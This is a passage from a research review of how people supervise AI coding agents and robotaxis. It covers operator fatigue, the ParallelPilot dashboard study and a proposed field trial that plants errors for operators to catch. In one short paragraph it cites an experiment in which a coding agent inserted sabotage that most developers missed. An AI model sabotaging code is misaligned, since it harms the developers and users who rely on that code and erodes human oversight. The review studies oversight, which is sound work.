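Each participant worked on two small projects, a dating app and a shopping app, with six tickets in each. They had 20 minutes per project and used ParallelPilot for one. For the other, they used GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, and could open several sessions and keep their own notes. The researchers varied which project came first and which was done with ParallelPilot. All participants had tried running agents in parallel, but 15 of the 16 described themselves as beginners or somewhat experienced at it.

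| Measure | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 | Yes |
| Tickets completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 | Yes |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 | Yes |
| Tracking the agents took a lot of effort (1 to 7) | 4.63 | 2.75 | Yes |
| Switching sessions disrupted focus (1 to 7) | 4.50 | 2.69 | Yes |
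| Constantly switching instead of progressing (1 to 7) | 3.81 | 2.25 | Yes |
| Noticed when an agent finished, stalled or needed input (1 to 7) | 3.63 | 6.19 | Yes |
| Felt in control of the agents (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.31 | No |
| Interventions successfully redirected the agent (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.13 | No |

With the tool, throughput rose by 63% and participants ran about one more agent at peak. Fourteen of the 16 participants finished all six tickets with the tool, compared with eight without it. Those who finished had no more tickets to work on, so the number completed may understate the gain.

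Some of the benefit may have come from instruction rather than software. Participants watched a five-minute video about the tool and the five practices behind it, but only before the ParallelPilot block. Six of the eight people who used the tool first said they later applied what they had learned when working without it, such as by asking the assistant which tasks would touch the same files. A short lesson alone might therefore provide part of the improvement. The carry-over would also have raised these participants' scores without the tool, making the measured difference smaller.

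The experiment tested the three parts together, so it cannot show which of them helped. In an exploratory analysis, participants whose ratings of planning and coordination improved the most also tended to gain the most in tickets per minute. Those whose monitoring ratings improved more tended to feel more efficient, but the link with completing more work was not significant. The planner may therefore have produced most of the extra output while the dashboard made the work feel easier, but this is tentative because the analysis covered only 16 people and did not correct for multiple comparisons.

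The ratings may also be biased, because participants worked for the company whose researchers had built the tool and knew which condition was the new one. The ticket counts are less prone to this bias because the researchers checked them against recordings and the resulting code.

### Noticing a problem and knowing how to fix it

Participants reported becoming much better at noticing when an agent needed them, but hardly any better at redirecting it. Their confidence in correcting agents and their trust in the output did not improve significantly either. With 16 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest improvement, so the tool may still have some effect on control. But the study did detect a rise of more than two and a half points in noticing, so any improvement in control is probably much smaller.

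A blinking card directs the developer to an agent but doesn't show whether the agent's approach is right. An agent working steadily on the wrong thing may never trigger a warning, because it is not stuck and has no questions. When asked which setup made the output easier to verify, nine participants saw no difference, four chose ParallelPilot and three chose working without it.

Participants also suggested that the tool had removed some useful effort. Two explained that checking sessions by hand refreshed their memory by forcing them to reconstruct what each agent was doing. They did this less with the dashboard. One described "giving up my internal representation", and another tended to keep moving forward and was less likely to inspect the work closely. The lumberjack effect may arise in the same way. Long and colleagues did not test participants' knowledge of the code, so the evidence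 for this loss is a few interview comments.

If the loss is real, it would matter more after several hours than after 20 minutes. A developer can probably remember six tickets for one 20-minute block without reading the log. By late afternoon, she may have to judge whether an agent's approach is right without having followed its work since lunch. The log could help her then, so the short blocks may have hidden much of its value. Participants rated the log the least useful part of the tool, at 5.09 out of 7, compared with 6.88 for the dashboard.

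### Finished tickets that nobody reviewed

Participants did not have to review the agents' code or merge it into a shared project, with or without the tool. The researchers confirmed that each completed ticket corresponded to a real change in the code, but not that the change was correct. The 63% increase is therefore an increase in code produced, which a developer in a real job would still have to check.

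Review time would shrink the gain from ParallelPilot even if the tool did not make reviewing harder. At the reported rates, a ticket took roughly 3.7 minutes without the tool and 2.2 minutes with it. If each ticket also needed five minutes of review, the totals would be 8.7 and 7.2 minutes, and the increase in throughput would fall from 63% to about 20%. The gain would disappear if developers who had relied on the dashboard knew the code less well and needed an extra minute and a half per review. These review times are hypothetical, but five minutes is not long for reviewing a change that someone else wrote.

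Skipping the review would preserve the speed but let through an unknown number of errors. Long and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Ye and colleagues, *Coding with "Enemy"*, in which 94% of more than 100 developers failed to detect sabotage by a coding agent. Even with explicit warnings from a monitor, 56% accepted the malicious code. A dashboard that delivers more code per hour is risky if its users are no better at judging that code. ParallelPilot's experiment included no planted errors to test whether they were.

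### Spending the saved effort on more agents

Participants used part of the relief to run more agents, with 3.25 running at peak instead of 2.31. They still rated tracking them as less effort, so they seem to have benefited overall during those 20 minutes. But they said they could comfortably supervise 4.00 agents in future with the tool, compared with 2.56 without it. Developers who act on that estimate could lose the rest of the relief.

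Suppose a tool reduces the effort of tracking each agent by a share *s*. An operator who supervised *n* agents before will be back at her original effort when she supervises

*n* / (1 − *s*)

agents. Going from 2.56 agents to 4.00 would cancel a saving of 36% per agent. This assumes that effort simply adds up across agents. Xu and colleagues' students found two agents at once harder than the same work with one at a time, which suggests that effort grows faster than that and that fewer extra agents would be enough to cancel the saving.

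Tracking is also only part of what tires an operator, who has to answer questions and check code for each finished ticket. If the number of requests per ticket stays the same, a programmer who used to answer 60 permission requests by eleven o'clock would answer about 98 at the higher throughput. Each request might interrupt her less, but she would have less waiting time between them. An operator can therefore spend less effort on each agent and still be as tired at the end of the day, or more so.

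Developers may use the effort a dashboard saves to run more agents instead of resting. One of the interviewed developers wanted to "scale by running multiple concurrent sessions", and the eight-month study at a US technology firm found that AI tools increased workload. An employer who wanted a dashboard to reduce fatigue would probably also have to limit the number of agents. Long and colleagues let participants choose how many agents to run, so their experiment does not show how much relief the tool provides when that number is fixed.

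The test for decline over time cannot be applied to ParallelPilot, because the study did not measure fatigue and participants rated their effort only once per condition, after no more than 20 minutes of coding. The only comparison over time is between the first and second blocks of the 80-minute session. Ratings of supervision load averaged 3.60 after the first block and 3.27 after the second, but the difference was not significant. Practice could have offset any tiredness, and there was little time for it to build up.

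### The survey of 203 developers

Developers outside the experiment also report that agents save work and that supervising them is demanding. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in 25 countries in August and September 2026. Of these, 83% agreed that agents had reduced their workload, and 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely mentally demanding. Half of the respondents (101) gave both answers.

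An agent can reduce a developer's workload and still leave the job demanding, because it takes over hours of typing and leaves fewer but harder tasks. A lighter workload also seems to have made little difference to how demanding people found supervision. About 60% of those who reported a reduced workload rated at least five activities as very or extremely demanding, compared with 63% of the whole sample. If an employer asks only whether agents have reduced workload, many people who find supervision exhausting or close to it will say yes.

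| Supervision activity | Rated very or extremely demanding |
|---|---|
| Working out what unfamiliar code does and checking it | 59% |
| Keeping track of what has changed in different files, sessions or agents | 58% |
| Not being sure that the agent's work is right and finished | 57% |

ParallelPilot addresses the tracking in the middle row. Its results give little reason to think it helps with the other two burdens, which were just as common.

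Demanding supervision may also affect which code developers approve. Half of the respondents agreed that they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Agreement was higher among people who found it more demanding to monitor agents while doing other tasks (a correlation of 0.24) and among people who felt more pressure to keep up with others (0.21). These correlations are weak, and causation could run in either direction, since someone who approves code without understanding it may find the agents harder to monitor afterwards. Still, the link with pressure fits the worry that developers will use any time they save to produce more.

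The survey did not measure fatigue or performance. Its workload question asked respondents only once whether they agreed with a general statement, so it cannot show whether supervision becomes harder during a day. One respondent wrote that the shift from writing code to reviewing it "changes how engineering fatigue feels over a long work week".

The sample may not represent developers in general. Wu and colleagues recruited through social media, referrals and a paid survey platform, and nearly two-thirds of respondents lived in the United States. They discarded 380 of 583 submissions, many because people had finished implausibly fast. The main results were in the same direction in both recruitment groups, which makes it less likely that careless or automated answers produced them.

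### Deployments lasting days or weeks

Real use over weeks could show whether a dashboard's relief lasts. Long and colleagues cite two projects that tried such tools for longer than a laboratory session. In one, described in *Managing Multi-Agent Research Systems* (2026), Kitano and colleagues deployed three research agents at the same time for six weeks. Long and colleagues report that running the agents in parallel increased the burden of oversight, and that the researchers sorted the agents' records into categories because users could not manage the amount of information. They do not state how many people took part or how the researchers measured the burden. Their account is therefore stronger evidence that better displays are needed than that a display relieved anyone.

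The other project was earlier and had the same lead researcher. *DoubleAgents* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for organizing academic events by email. An agent keeps track of who has replied, proposes the next step and drafts the messages. A dashboard shows the schedule and correspondence. The organizer's corrections become written rules that the agent follows later.

Two PhD students used it for three real events:

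| Event | Organizer | Length | Speakers invited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn seminar | First | 7 days | 10 |
| Workshop panel | Second | 4 days | 6 |
| Spring seminar | First | 12 days | 11 |

The researchers logged emails, schedule changes and edits to the rules, and asked the organizers about their experience at regular check-ins. The first organizer said the system had saved a lot of time, and the second could see where things stood without searching his inbox. The researchers also report that the accumulated rules reduced review.

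The *ParallelPilot* paper concludes from these deployments that such support saved time and reduced review effort. That is a generous reading of comments from two people. The paper reports no measured working hours and no comparison with organizing an event by hand. Each organizer also spent more than two hours rehearsing with simulated speakers before the first real email went out, which is a lot of preparation for inviting six to eleven people.

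The deployments are also weak evidence about supervising several agents, because a single agent managed all the email conversations that the organizers followed. The organizers also kept the power to approve every action. They had to remember the state of each conversation, much as a programmer has to remember the state of each session, but there was no risk that two agents would make conflicting changes.

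The figures on effort come from a separate laboratory study, in which ten people used DoubleAgents to schedule simulated seminars for an hour on each of two consecutive days. Their average effort rating fell from 3.20 to 1.88 out of 7, a change just short of statistical significance (*p* = .054). Everyone used the system on both days, so practice with the task could explain the fall equally well. Participants also had a night's sleep between sessions, so the comparison is unsuitable for measuring fatigue that builds up during work.

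Some of the saved effort came from checking less. One participant planned to look at the dashboard's history instead of reading each reply. Another said she now skimmed most of the display because she trusted the system to flag anything unusual. In a separate technical test, the flagging was right in 93 of 100 cases. Long and colleagues do not report how many of the seven errors were unusual messages that the system failed to flag, which a user who skims is likely to miss. In the real deployments, nobody counted the mistakes that the organizers approved, so it is unknown whether reviewing less did any harm.

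## What the tests have in common, and why large realistic ones are rare

Researchers have tested remedies on students, air traffic controllers, service members, programmers and volunteers, mostly in simulations. The main exceptions are a military field exercise and a test in which two students used an email agent to organize real events.

| Test | Remedy | Setting | Participants | Agents per person | Session length | Fatigue measured? | Missed errors measured? |
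|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parasuraman and colleagues | Adaptive automation | Simulated reconnaissance | 16 young adults | 2 | 5-minute missions over about 2 hours | No | Yes, missed map changes |
| Di Flumeri and colleagues | Adaptive automation | Air traffic simulator | 14 controllers | 1 automated system | 45 minutes, twice | Only an EEG vigilance score | No |
| Wohleber and colleagues | More reliable advice | Simulated drone watch | 131 students | 4 | 2 hours | Yes | Overall accuracy only |
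| Smith and colleagues | Target cues | Sonar search without sleep | 36 service members | 1 | 4 sessions over 24 hours | Yes | Yes |
| Xu and colleagues | Explanatory interface | Simulated ship and vehicles | 34 undergraduates | 1 or 2 | Not reported | No | Overall accuracy only |
| Planke and colleagues | Grouping drones | Simulated wildfire search | 5 students | 3 to more than 6 | 30 minutes | No | Only unfinished tasks |
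| Adams and colleagues | None compared | Field exercise | 2 commanders | Up to about 125 | 12 shifts, some of 2 hours or more | Yes | No |
| Anthropic's planted commands | Automated review | Coding test environment | 1,053 paid testers | 1 | Varied; some answered over 50 requests | No | Yes |
| Yan | Standing rules | Simulated assistant | 113 people | 1 | About 11 minutes | No | Yes |
| Hossain and colleagues | Explanatory approval screen | Simulated office agent | 80 volunteers | 1 | About 20 minutes | No | Yes |
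| Long and colleagues, ParallelPilot | Dashboard | Small coding projects | 16 developers | 2 or 3 at peak | 20 minutes, twice | No | No |
| Long and colleagues, DoubleAgents | Dashboard and rules | Real event planning | 2 PhD students | 1 | 4 to 12 days | No | No |

No test in the table combined real work, several agents per person, a measure of fatigue and a count of missed errors. Adams and colleagues tracked commanders' fatigue but not the hazards the commanders missed. The DoubleAgents test involved real work, but only two organizers and one agent.

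Only Wohleber's and Smith's teams measured both fatigue and the accuracy of people's decisions. In both experiments, everyone who was tired had help from the software, so neither can show how much it slowed the decline. None of the five tests with coding or office agents measured fatigue, although approval fatigue is one reason software companies have cut permission requests.

The sessions were also short compared with the work they represent. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, point out that people who oversee AI have to monitor it for long periods, which can be monotonous. But participants in their workshops had 20 minutes to check the marks an AI had given to two sets of 41 student answers. Many checked every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. The workshops could not show how carefully participants would have checked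 after a whole day of this work.

### The scale of current deployments

People already use coding agents for much longer than any experiment has lasted. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 sessions of Claude Code from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026, and reports that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. One week of that use is 60 times as long as ParallelPilot's participants spent with the dashboard.

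Robotaxi companies have disclosed more than most about the people who support their vehicles, because US Senator Edward Markey asked about them. In February 2026, he wrote to seven companies about their remote assistants, who advise driverless vehicles from an office. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that month, and all seven had replied by the end of March.

According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote assistants are on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles that provides over 400,000 rides a week. That is about 43 vehicles per assistant, but Waymo explained in its reply to the senator that assistants do not each watch a set of vehicles. When a vehicle meets an ambiguous situation, it sends a request to a free, qualified assistant and keeps driving itself while it waits. The assistant gives advice within seconds and returns to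 the pool. In most cases, the vehicle has already resolved the question by then.

An assistant's load therefore depends on the number of requests, which can rise suddenly across the whole fleet. During a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025, groups of Waymo vehicles stopped at intersections. Waymo later said a surge in requests had overwhelmed its remote assistance (Thubron, *Tesla says its US-based robotaxi support is better than Waymo's Philippines team*). An experiment with four independent agents would not show how operators cope when hundreds of vehicles need help for the same reason.

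Four of the companies described their shifts:

| Company | Shift | Breaks | Rules on fatigue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 12 hours, day or night, for 3 or 4 days at a time | Lunch and other breaks, away from the workstation | Training, time off for fatigue, no retaliation for reporting it |
| May Mobility | 8 hours 15 minutes, including breaks | 10 minutes for every 75 worked, plus 30 minutes for lunch | Question about rest before each shift; tired assistants stop work without discipline |
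| Tesla | 7.5 hours of active work, for at most 5 days in a row | Two of 15 minutes, plus 30 minutes for lunch | Operators who report fatigue need not continue |
| Waymo | About 9 hours, such as 9 pm to 6 am | Assistants can log out when tired | Program that assesses cognitive overload |

May Mobility's schedule comes closest to what the vigilance research recommends, because it limits work without a break to 75 minutes. However, detection in Mackworth's test fell most steeply in the first half hour, well before that limit. Assistants who answer requests may also tire differently from people who watch for rare events. Aurora's 12-hour shifts carry more risk of fatigue from long hours and night work, though its staff get three or four days off in a row. Waymo's system makes it easy for assistants to stop by giving their requests to someone else, but they have to notice that they are tired.

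The replies contain no data on whether any of these rules reduce fatigue or errors. The companies' schedules differ enough to suggest a comparison, but their vehicles, roads and assistants' tasks differ too.

### Rare errors and scarce experts

Serious errors are rare in real work, so a short study will include few of them unless researchers add more. Half the requests in Hossain and colleagues' experiment were unsafe. If they had used a realistic share, most participants would probably have seen no unsafe request in 20 minutes. But adding so many unsafe requests gives people good reason to stay suspicious.

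Anthropic's test came closer to real conditions by planting one dangerous command per session. The cost was that each tester provided only one result.

Naturally occurring errors come to light one at a time. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes two crashes in Austin that apparently happened while remote operators were driving. In July 2025, after a safety monitor asked for help, an operator took over the car, sped up, and drove over a curb into a metal fence. In January 2026, another operator hit a construction barricade at about 9 mph. Two crashes are too few to show whether operators make more mistakes late in a shift, and the published account omits how long the operators had been working.

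In a third case, a remote assistant was advising the vehicle rather than driving it. According to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), federal investigators found that a Waymo vehicle illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from the assistant. The senator's staff ask whether the assistant had a US driver's licence and whether a slow connection had delayed the video, but not how long the assistant had been on duty.

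Most mistakes by remote assistants probably never appear in crash reports, so a fatigue study that relied on those reports would undercount errors. The companies say that their vehicles reject unsafe advice, and a vehicle that has already solved its problem does not need the assistant's answer.

Expert operators are also scarce. Di Flumeri and colleagues had 14 professional controllers, too few for a statistical analysis of how vigilance changed over a session. Even Waymo, with 70 assistants on duty, would have a workforce of only about 300 if each worked 40 hours a week. The group doing any one job is smaller, because Waymo certifies assistants for particular types of request and reserves collisions and other emergencies for a senior team. Training substitutes takes time; Motional's program for its remote staff lasts about 60 days.

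Researchers therefore often use students, who are easier to recruit but may tire at different points from people who do the job every day. The OFFSET exercise had the opposite problem because its commanders had helped to build the system.

### Systems that change during a study

The OFFSET commanders often went back to developing their system after a shift, so the robots they supervised changed somewhat from week to week. Commercial systems also change. Motional told the senator that about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 involved unusual stationary obstacles. Its vehicles have since become better at changing lanes and avoiding such obstacles, which now account for about 6% of interactions. If a trial had run over those years, any change in operators' fatigue could have come from the change in their work.

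Coding agents can change within months. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that the longest 0.1% of Claude Code's stretches of work without human intervention grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, though the typical stretch stayed at about 45 seconds. A dashboard designed for the earlier version might have had to cover much longer periods of unsupervised work by the end of a study.

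Even if the company freezes the software at the researchers' request, the agent's behavior may still change during the test. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* explains that an agent that remembers earlier work can behave differently a week later without an update. Erasing its memory before every session would keep the test constant but remove an ability the operator relies on in real work.

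The same agent can also behave differently on the same task. In one of the paper's scenarios, two military staffs give a planning system the same problem and receive different plans, neither of them wrong. Two operators in a trial would also face somewhat different problems, and this variation might hide an aid's modest benefit. The paper cites an analysis of ten recent methods for coordinating agents, which found that the reported effects of seven were smaller than the differences between repeated runs.

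### Remedies introduced together

Long and colleagues tested the parts of ParallelPilot together, so they could not separate the effects of each part. Employers also combine remedies. May Mobility asks its assistants whether they are well rested, has a manager assess them before each shift, requires regular breaks, keeps phones out of reach and provides a quiet room, all for the same small group of people. An employer who wants fewer errors has little reason to introduce cheap precautions one at a time, but if errors fall after several are introduced together, nobody can tell which one was responsible.

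### What companies record and what they publish

Software companies have the most detailed records of how people supervise agents, but they tend to report what their systems count automatically. Anthropic's main result for sandboxing was 84% fewer permission prompts, and ParallelPilot's was 63% more tickets per minute. Checking whether an operator was right to approve something takes a skilled person's time, which is already scarce. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

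Robotaxi companies seem to have more of the data a fatigue study needs. Aurora records every remote session and links it to the person who handled it. May Mobility records its assistants' screens throughout their shifts. Waymo scores its assistants on accuracy and speed, and checks samples of their work. If a company matched such scores with how long each assistant had been on shift, it could see whether errors increased from hour to hour. It would also have to account for the difficulty of requests, since Friday night traffic may cause more mistakes than a quiet morning.

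The companies' replies to Senator Edward J. Markey include no such analysis. According to his office, all seven companies refused to disclose how often their assistants intervene. Waymo also withheld its ratio of operators to vehicles as confidential business information.

The companies have some reason for caution. Waymo argues that rivals could infer its engineering progress from the number of help requests, and May Mobility argues that figures without a common standard could mislead people. But these objections apply less to a figure such as the percentage change in errors between the second and eighth hour of a shift, which a company could publish without revealing the number of requests.

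In 2025, Waymo let the certification company TÜV SÜD spend several days at one of its facilities comparing its program's training and procedures with an industry standard. Such an inspection can confirm that assistants have been trained and follow the rules, but it would take data on their decisions to show that they catch as many problems at 5 am as at 10 pm.

### Privacy and job security

Measuring fatigue at work means collecting sensitive information about employees. Di Flumeri and colleagues recorded controllers' brain activity, while Adams and colleagues recorded heart rate, breathing, posture and voice. Such data could also reveal illness, stress or poor sleep. Volunteers in an experiment can usually expect their results not to affect their careers, but an employee may worry that a manager will use the data to decide who gets night shifts or who keeps their job.

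Questionnaires intrude less, but they depend on honest answers. Tesla says its operators may stop work if they report symptoms of fatigue, but also that "drowsy or fatigued driving" means immediate removal from duty and possibly dismissal. Waymo withdraws assistants' certification as soon as they make a mistake and requires more training before they return. These rules may protect the public, but they also give operators a reason to hide tiredness and errors. Aurora and May Mobility promise not to punish people who report fatigue. If researchers compared fatigue ratings across these companies, the highest ratings might come from the company where staff felt safest reporting fatigue, even if they were no more tired than staff elsewhere.

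### Planted errors and withheld help in live work

Anthropic's planted commands were harmless because they were only text on a screen. In live work, someone has to make sure a planted error does no harm if the operator misses it. If the operator approves a fake request to delete files, software can still block the deletion. A fake request to a robotaxi assistant is harder to justify, because it takes a trained person away from vehicles that may need help.

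Errors planted earlier in an agent's work carry more risk. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems* proposes inserting known faults into the messages agents send one another, to see how far the faults spread and whether the system detects them. Engineers have long tested equipment this way, but each agent that passes on an error can make it look more credible, and later decisions may depend on it before anyone steps in. The method therefore suits a test system better than one directing real units.

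Withholding a remedy can also do harm, so a group that goes without it becomes harder to justify as the evidence for the remedy grows. Half of Wohleber's students had software that was right only 60% of the time, which was acceptable because the drones and tanks were simulated. No employer should knowingly give real operators worse advice than it has available. The most direct test of May Mobility's breaks would be to make some assistants work without them while passengers relied on the assistants' judgement.

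### What testers and regulators ask for

Armed forces are already acquiring systems of AI agents, so one might expect military testers to require evidence about how many agents one person can supervise. In June 2026, the US Department of War launched Agent Network, in which AI agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. The department promised rigorous testing and oversight.

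*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems* reviews 240 documented testing practices. It lists a manageable span of supervision as one condition for effective oversight, but it proposes no limit on the number of agents and does not assess whether current methods could establish one. It also reports that the time available to step in is one of the best predictors of whether a remote operator takes over successfully, and often matters more than experience.

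The paper gives two reasons. Evidence about supervision requires experiments with people, which the practices reviewed in the paper do not include. It also requires a stable system, because testers can only judge whether an operator trusts an agent too much if they know how well the agent performs. The paper calls the lack of such evidence the largest gap in its field. It argues that until testers have criteria for workload and time to intervene, promises of human oversight will rest on an operator being present, without evidence that she is exercising oversight.

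One of its scenarios shows why a fixed limit would be hard to set. A system reallocates tasks whenever the status of a military unit changes, so the number of items each officer must monitor depends on how fast the system produces them. Officers have the least time per item when the fighting is most intense. The paper recommends recording how often officers reject the system's proposals, and why. That would help, although a low rejection rate can also mean the proposals are good.

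Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues describe the same danger in their study for the Australian government, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026). The failures they list as concerns of AI safety researchers include oversight that becomes saturated faster than people can intervene.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, override its output and stop it. The article does not mention fatigue or explicitly require evidence that people can still do these things after several hours. A company could therefore document a clear display and a working stop button without testing anyone at the end of a shift.

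The word "effectively" arguably requires more. Faas and colleagues cite a definition by Sterz and colleagues under which an overseer is effective only if she has the power to intervene, enough knowledge, suitable motives and control over her own actions, which she lacks if she is fatigued. Under that definition, evidence about fatigue is relevant to whether a company has met its duty. But the definition comes from a philosophical account, which the article does not adopt.

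The senator's staff found no federal standards for remote assistance of robotaxis in the United States. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman (2026) argues that the question is whether a robotaxi and its remote assistant are acceptably safe together. A regulator who took this view would need to know how the pair performs in the last hour of a night shift, as well as how the vehicle performs alone.

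## How a field trial could test a fatigue remedy

Evidence about the last hour of a shift has to come from people doing their ordinary jobs, and research in two other professions shows that such trials are possible. In England, two experts separately examine each woman's mammograms for breast cancer. They normally read each batch of 30 to 50 women's mammograms in the same order, so if both get tired, it happens while they are reading the same cases. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2014), in *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*, planned a trial in which software would reverse the order for one of the two readers in a random half of the batches. According to *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, the trial covered 1,194,147 women at 46 centres. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) report in *Fatigue and vigilance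 in medical experts detecting breast cancer* that the change had no effect in short work sessions.

CO-OPS had to be so large because cancer is rare. Screening found 7.8 cancers per 1,000 women, and detecting a rise of 0.5 per 1,000 required about half a million women in each group. Airports avoid this problem by adding simulated threats. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes software that projects recorded images of threats, such as guns and knives, onto scans of real luggage. The 2024 mammography paper cites a study that used simulated threats and found no difference in detection between screeners who worked for the usual 20 minutes and screeners who could continue for up to 60 and choose their own breaks.

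A trial with AI agents could combine CO-OPS's random assignment in ordinary work with the airports' planted errors.

### The design

Suppose a software company has 24 teams of five programmers, and each programmer already supervises about four coding agents. Researchers want to test two remedies. In the first, a trained colleague takes over each programmer's agents for 15 minutes every 90 minutes. One reliever can cover a team of five and still have 15 minutes to herself in each cycle. The second is an approval screen that, like Hossain and colleagues' consequence screen, shows the combined effect of an agent's actions.

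Relief is close to what Mitchell and colleagues propose. They recommend enforced breaks, and shifts that divide long-running or high-stakes oversight among several people so that operators can rest without holding up the work. The paper does not test these proposals.

The trial has three periods of four weeks. A random draw decides which remedy each team gets first, and when.

| Teams | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 5–8 | Weeks 9–12 |
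|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Neither | Relief | Both |
| 6 | Neither | Screen | Both |
| 6 | Neither | Both | Both |
| 6 | Neither | Neither | Both |

This is a variant of the stepped wedge trial, in which groups start a remedy at randomly chosen times until all of them have it. *Design, rationale and analysis plan for the Stand Up for Health trial* describes a stepped wedge trial in 11 contact centres with five possible sequences. Managers may accept this design more readily than one in which some teams never get the remedy.

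Its weakness is that later weeks also differ from earlier ones in ways unrelated to the remedies. A new version of the agent might arrive in week 6, or a deadline in week 8. The main comparison should therefore be between teams in the same weeks, from week 5 to week 8. *Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial* says this approach preserves the randomization. The first four weeks show how each team performs without help. The last four show whether early benefits persist, although by then every team has the remedies.

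With only 24 teams, chance could put most of the experienced ones in the same row. Hargreaves, Prost and colleagues note in *How important is randomisation in a stepped wedge trial?* (2015) that stratified or matched randomization makes small groups more comparable. Researchers could sort the teams by experience and type of work, then draw lots within each category.

*Five questions to consider* argues that when a trial's main purpose is to measure a remedy's effect, researchers can justify making some teams wait for the remedy only if they doubt that it works. There is reason to doubt that breaks work. In the CO-OPS data, experts' cancer detection did not fall over the course of 200 cases without a break of 20 minutes or more, and they raised more false alarms just after a break. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues therefore recommend uninterrupted sessions of a length the expert chooses. A programmer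 returning from a break also has to work out what four agents did while she was away.

Half the teams in each row keep four agents per person throughout, and the other half choose their own number. Results from the fixed teams show a remedy's effect at a given load, while results from the free teams show what would happen if a company introduced the remedy and let people choose how many agents to run, as ParallelPilot's participants did when they ran more. If relief slows the decline only in the fixed teams, operators in the free teams may have used the benefit to run extra agents, and researchers could check this in the logs.

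Researchers would record whole shifts and compare the first two hours with the last two. A shorter final window could hide fatigue, because the students in Wohleber's study recovered in the last fifteen minutes, when they could tell the session was almost over. Researchers would also need to count everyone who goes home early. If the most tired people leave, the late results will understate fatigue.

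The main outcome is the share of planted errors that operators stop, measured early and late in a shift. Researchers can then apply the decline-over-time test to these figures. Engineers also examine a random sample of the genuine requests that operators refused and approved, to check for false alarms.

Fatigue ratings, collected every two hours, would help show whether a smaller decline was related to tiredness. But they are a poor main outcome because people know when their team has received a remedy and may expect to feel better. *The stepped wedge trial design* raises the same concern about subjective outcomes in general.

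### Testing remedies separately and together

In weeks 5 to 8, twelve of the 24 teams have relief. Six of those twelve have the screen, as do six of the twelve teams without relief. The trial can therefore test both remedies with the same 24 teams. Comparing the teams that have relief with those that don't gives the average benefit of relief across teams with and without the screen.

The four rows also show roughly how the remedies combine. Suppose detection falls by 25 points over a shift with neither remedy, and by 15 points with either one alone. If the benefits add up, detection should fall by only 5 points with both. If it still falls by 15, the second remedy has added nothing, and the company can choose the cheaper one.

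Detecting an interaction between relief and the screen, where one changes the effect of the other, takes about four times as many operators as detecting an equally large effect of a single remedy. This is because the comparison depends on differences between four groups of six teams, instead of two groups of twelve. The same applies to testing whether a remedy works better with a fixed number of agents. A company with 24 teams could learn whether relief and the screen each help, but should treat any finding about the combination as provisional.

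A trial of adaptive automation would need a yoked comparison like the one Ruff and colleagues recommended, in which other teams get the same changes regardless of how tired they seem. Vogl warns that improvement after an intervention does not prove the intervention caused it, since the difficult period may have ended on its own. He suggests recording how often the system intervenes, how often it does so needlessly or too late, and how well people recover control afterwards.

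### How many operators the trial needs

Suppose operators stop 85% of planted errors early in a shift, with or without the remedy. Late in the shift, they stop 60% without it and 75% with it. The rate therefore falls by 25 points without the remedy and 10 points with it, and the trial has to detect the difference of *D* = 0.15.

There are four cells: early and late, with and without the remedy. The number of planted errors needed in each is

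*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × Σ *p*(1 − *p*) / *D*²

where *p* is the detection rate in a cell and the sum covers all four. The value 1.96 sets the usual 5% significance level. The value 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The sum is

0.1275 + 0.2400 + 0.1275 + 0.1875 = 0.6825

so *n* is about 7.85 × 0.6825 / 0.0225, or 238.

This would be enough if every planted error went to a different person, but one operator's results tend to resemble each other. The usual correction, which Taylor-Phillips and colleagues also used in planning CO-OPS, multiplies the sample by

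1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

where *m* is the number of results in each cluster and *ρ* measures how alike they are. With ten planted errors per operator in each cell and *ρ* = 0.1, the factor is 1.9. The trial then needs 238 × 1.9 / 10, or about 46 operators per group. In CO-OPS, the correction added only about 9%, because results for women in the same batch were barely related.

Members of a team may also resemble each other, since they share a manager, a project and a working day. If this raises the number of operators needed by another 20%, each side needs about 55, or 11 teams of five. Twelve teams on each side would leave a small margin for people who drop out. The results from weeks 1 to 4 could reduce the number needed, because each team also serves as its own comparison. *The batched stepped wedge design* lists this as an advantage of such trials but says the calculation has to account for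 changes over time as well as clustering.

The required trial size depends heavily on the assumptions. If the remedy prevents a 7.5-point drop in detection instead of a 15-point drop, each cell needs about 1,000 planted errors and each group about 190 operators, before any correction for teams. An 85% starting level may also be optimistic, since detection among Anthropic's testers fell from about 17% to 5%. If a remedy halved that decline, so that late detection was 11%, the trial would need about 930 planted errors per cell and 177 operators per group. A pilot study with a few teams should therefore measure detection before anyone sets the size of the trial.

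### How many errors to plant

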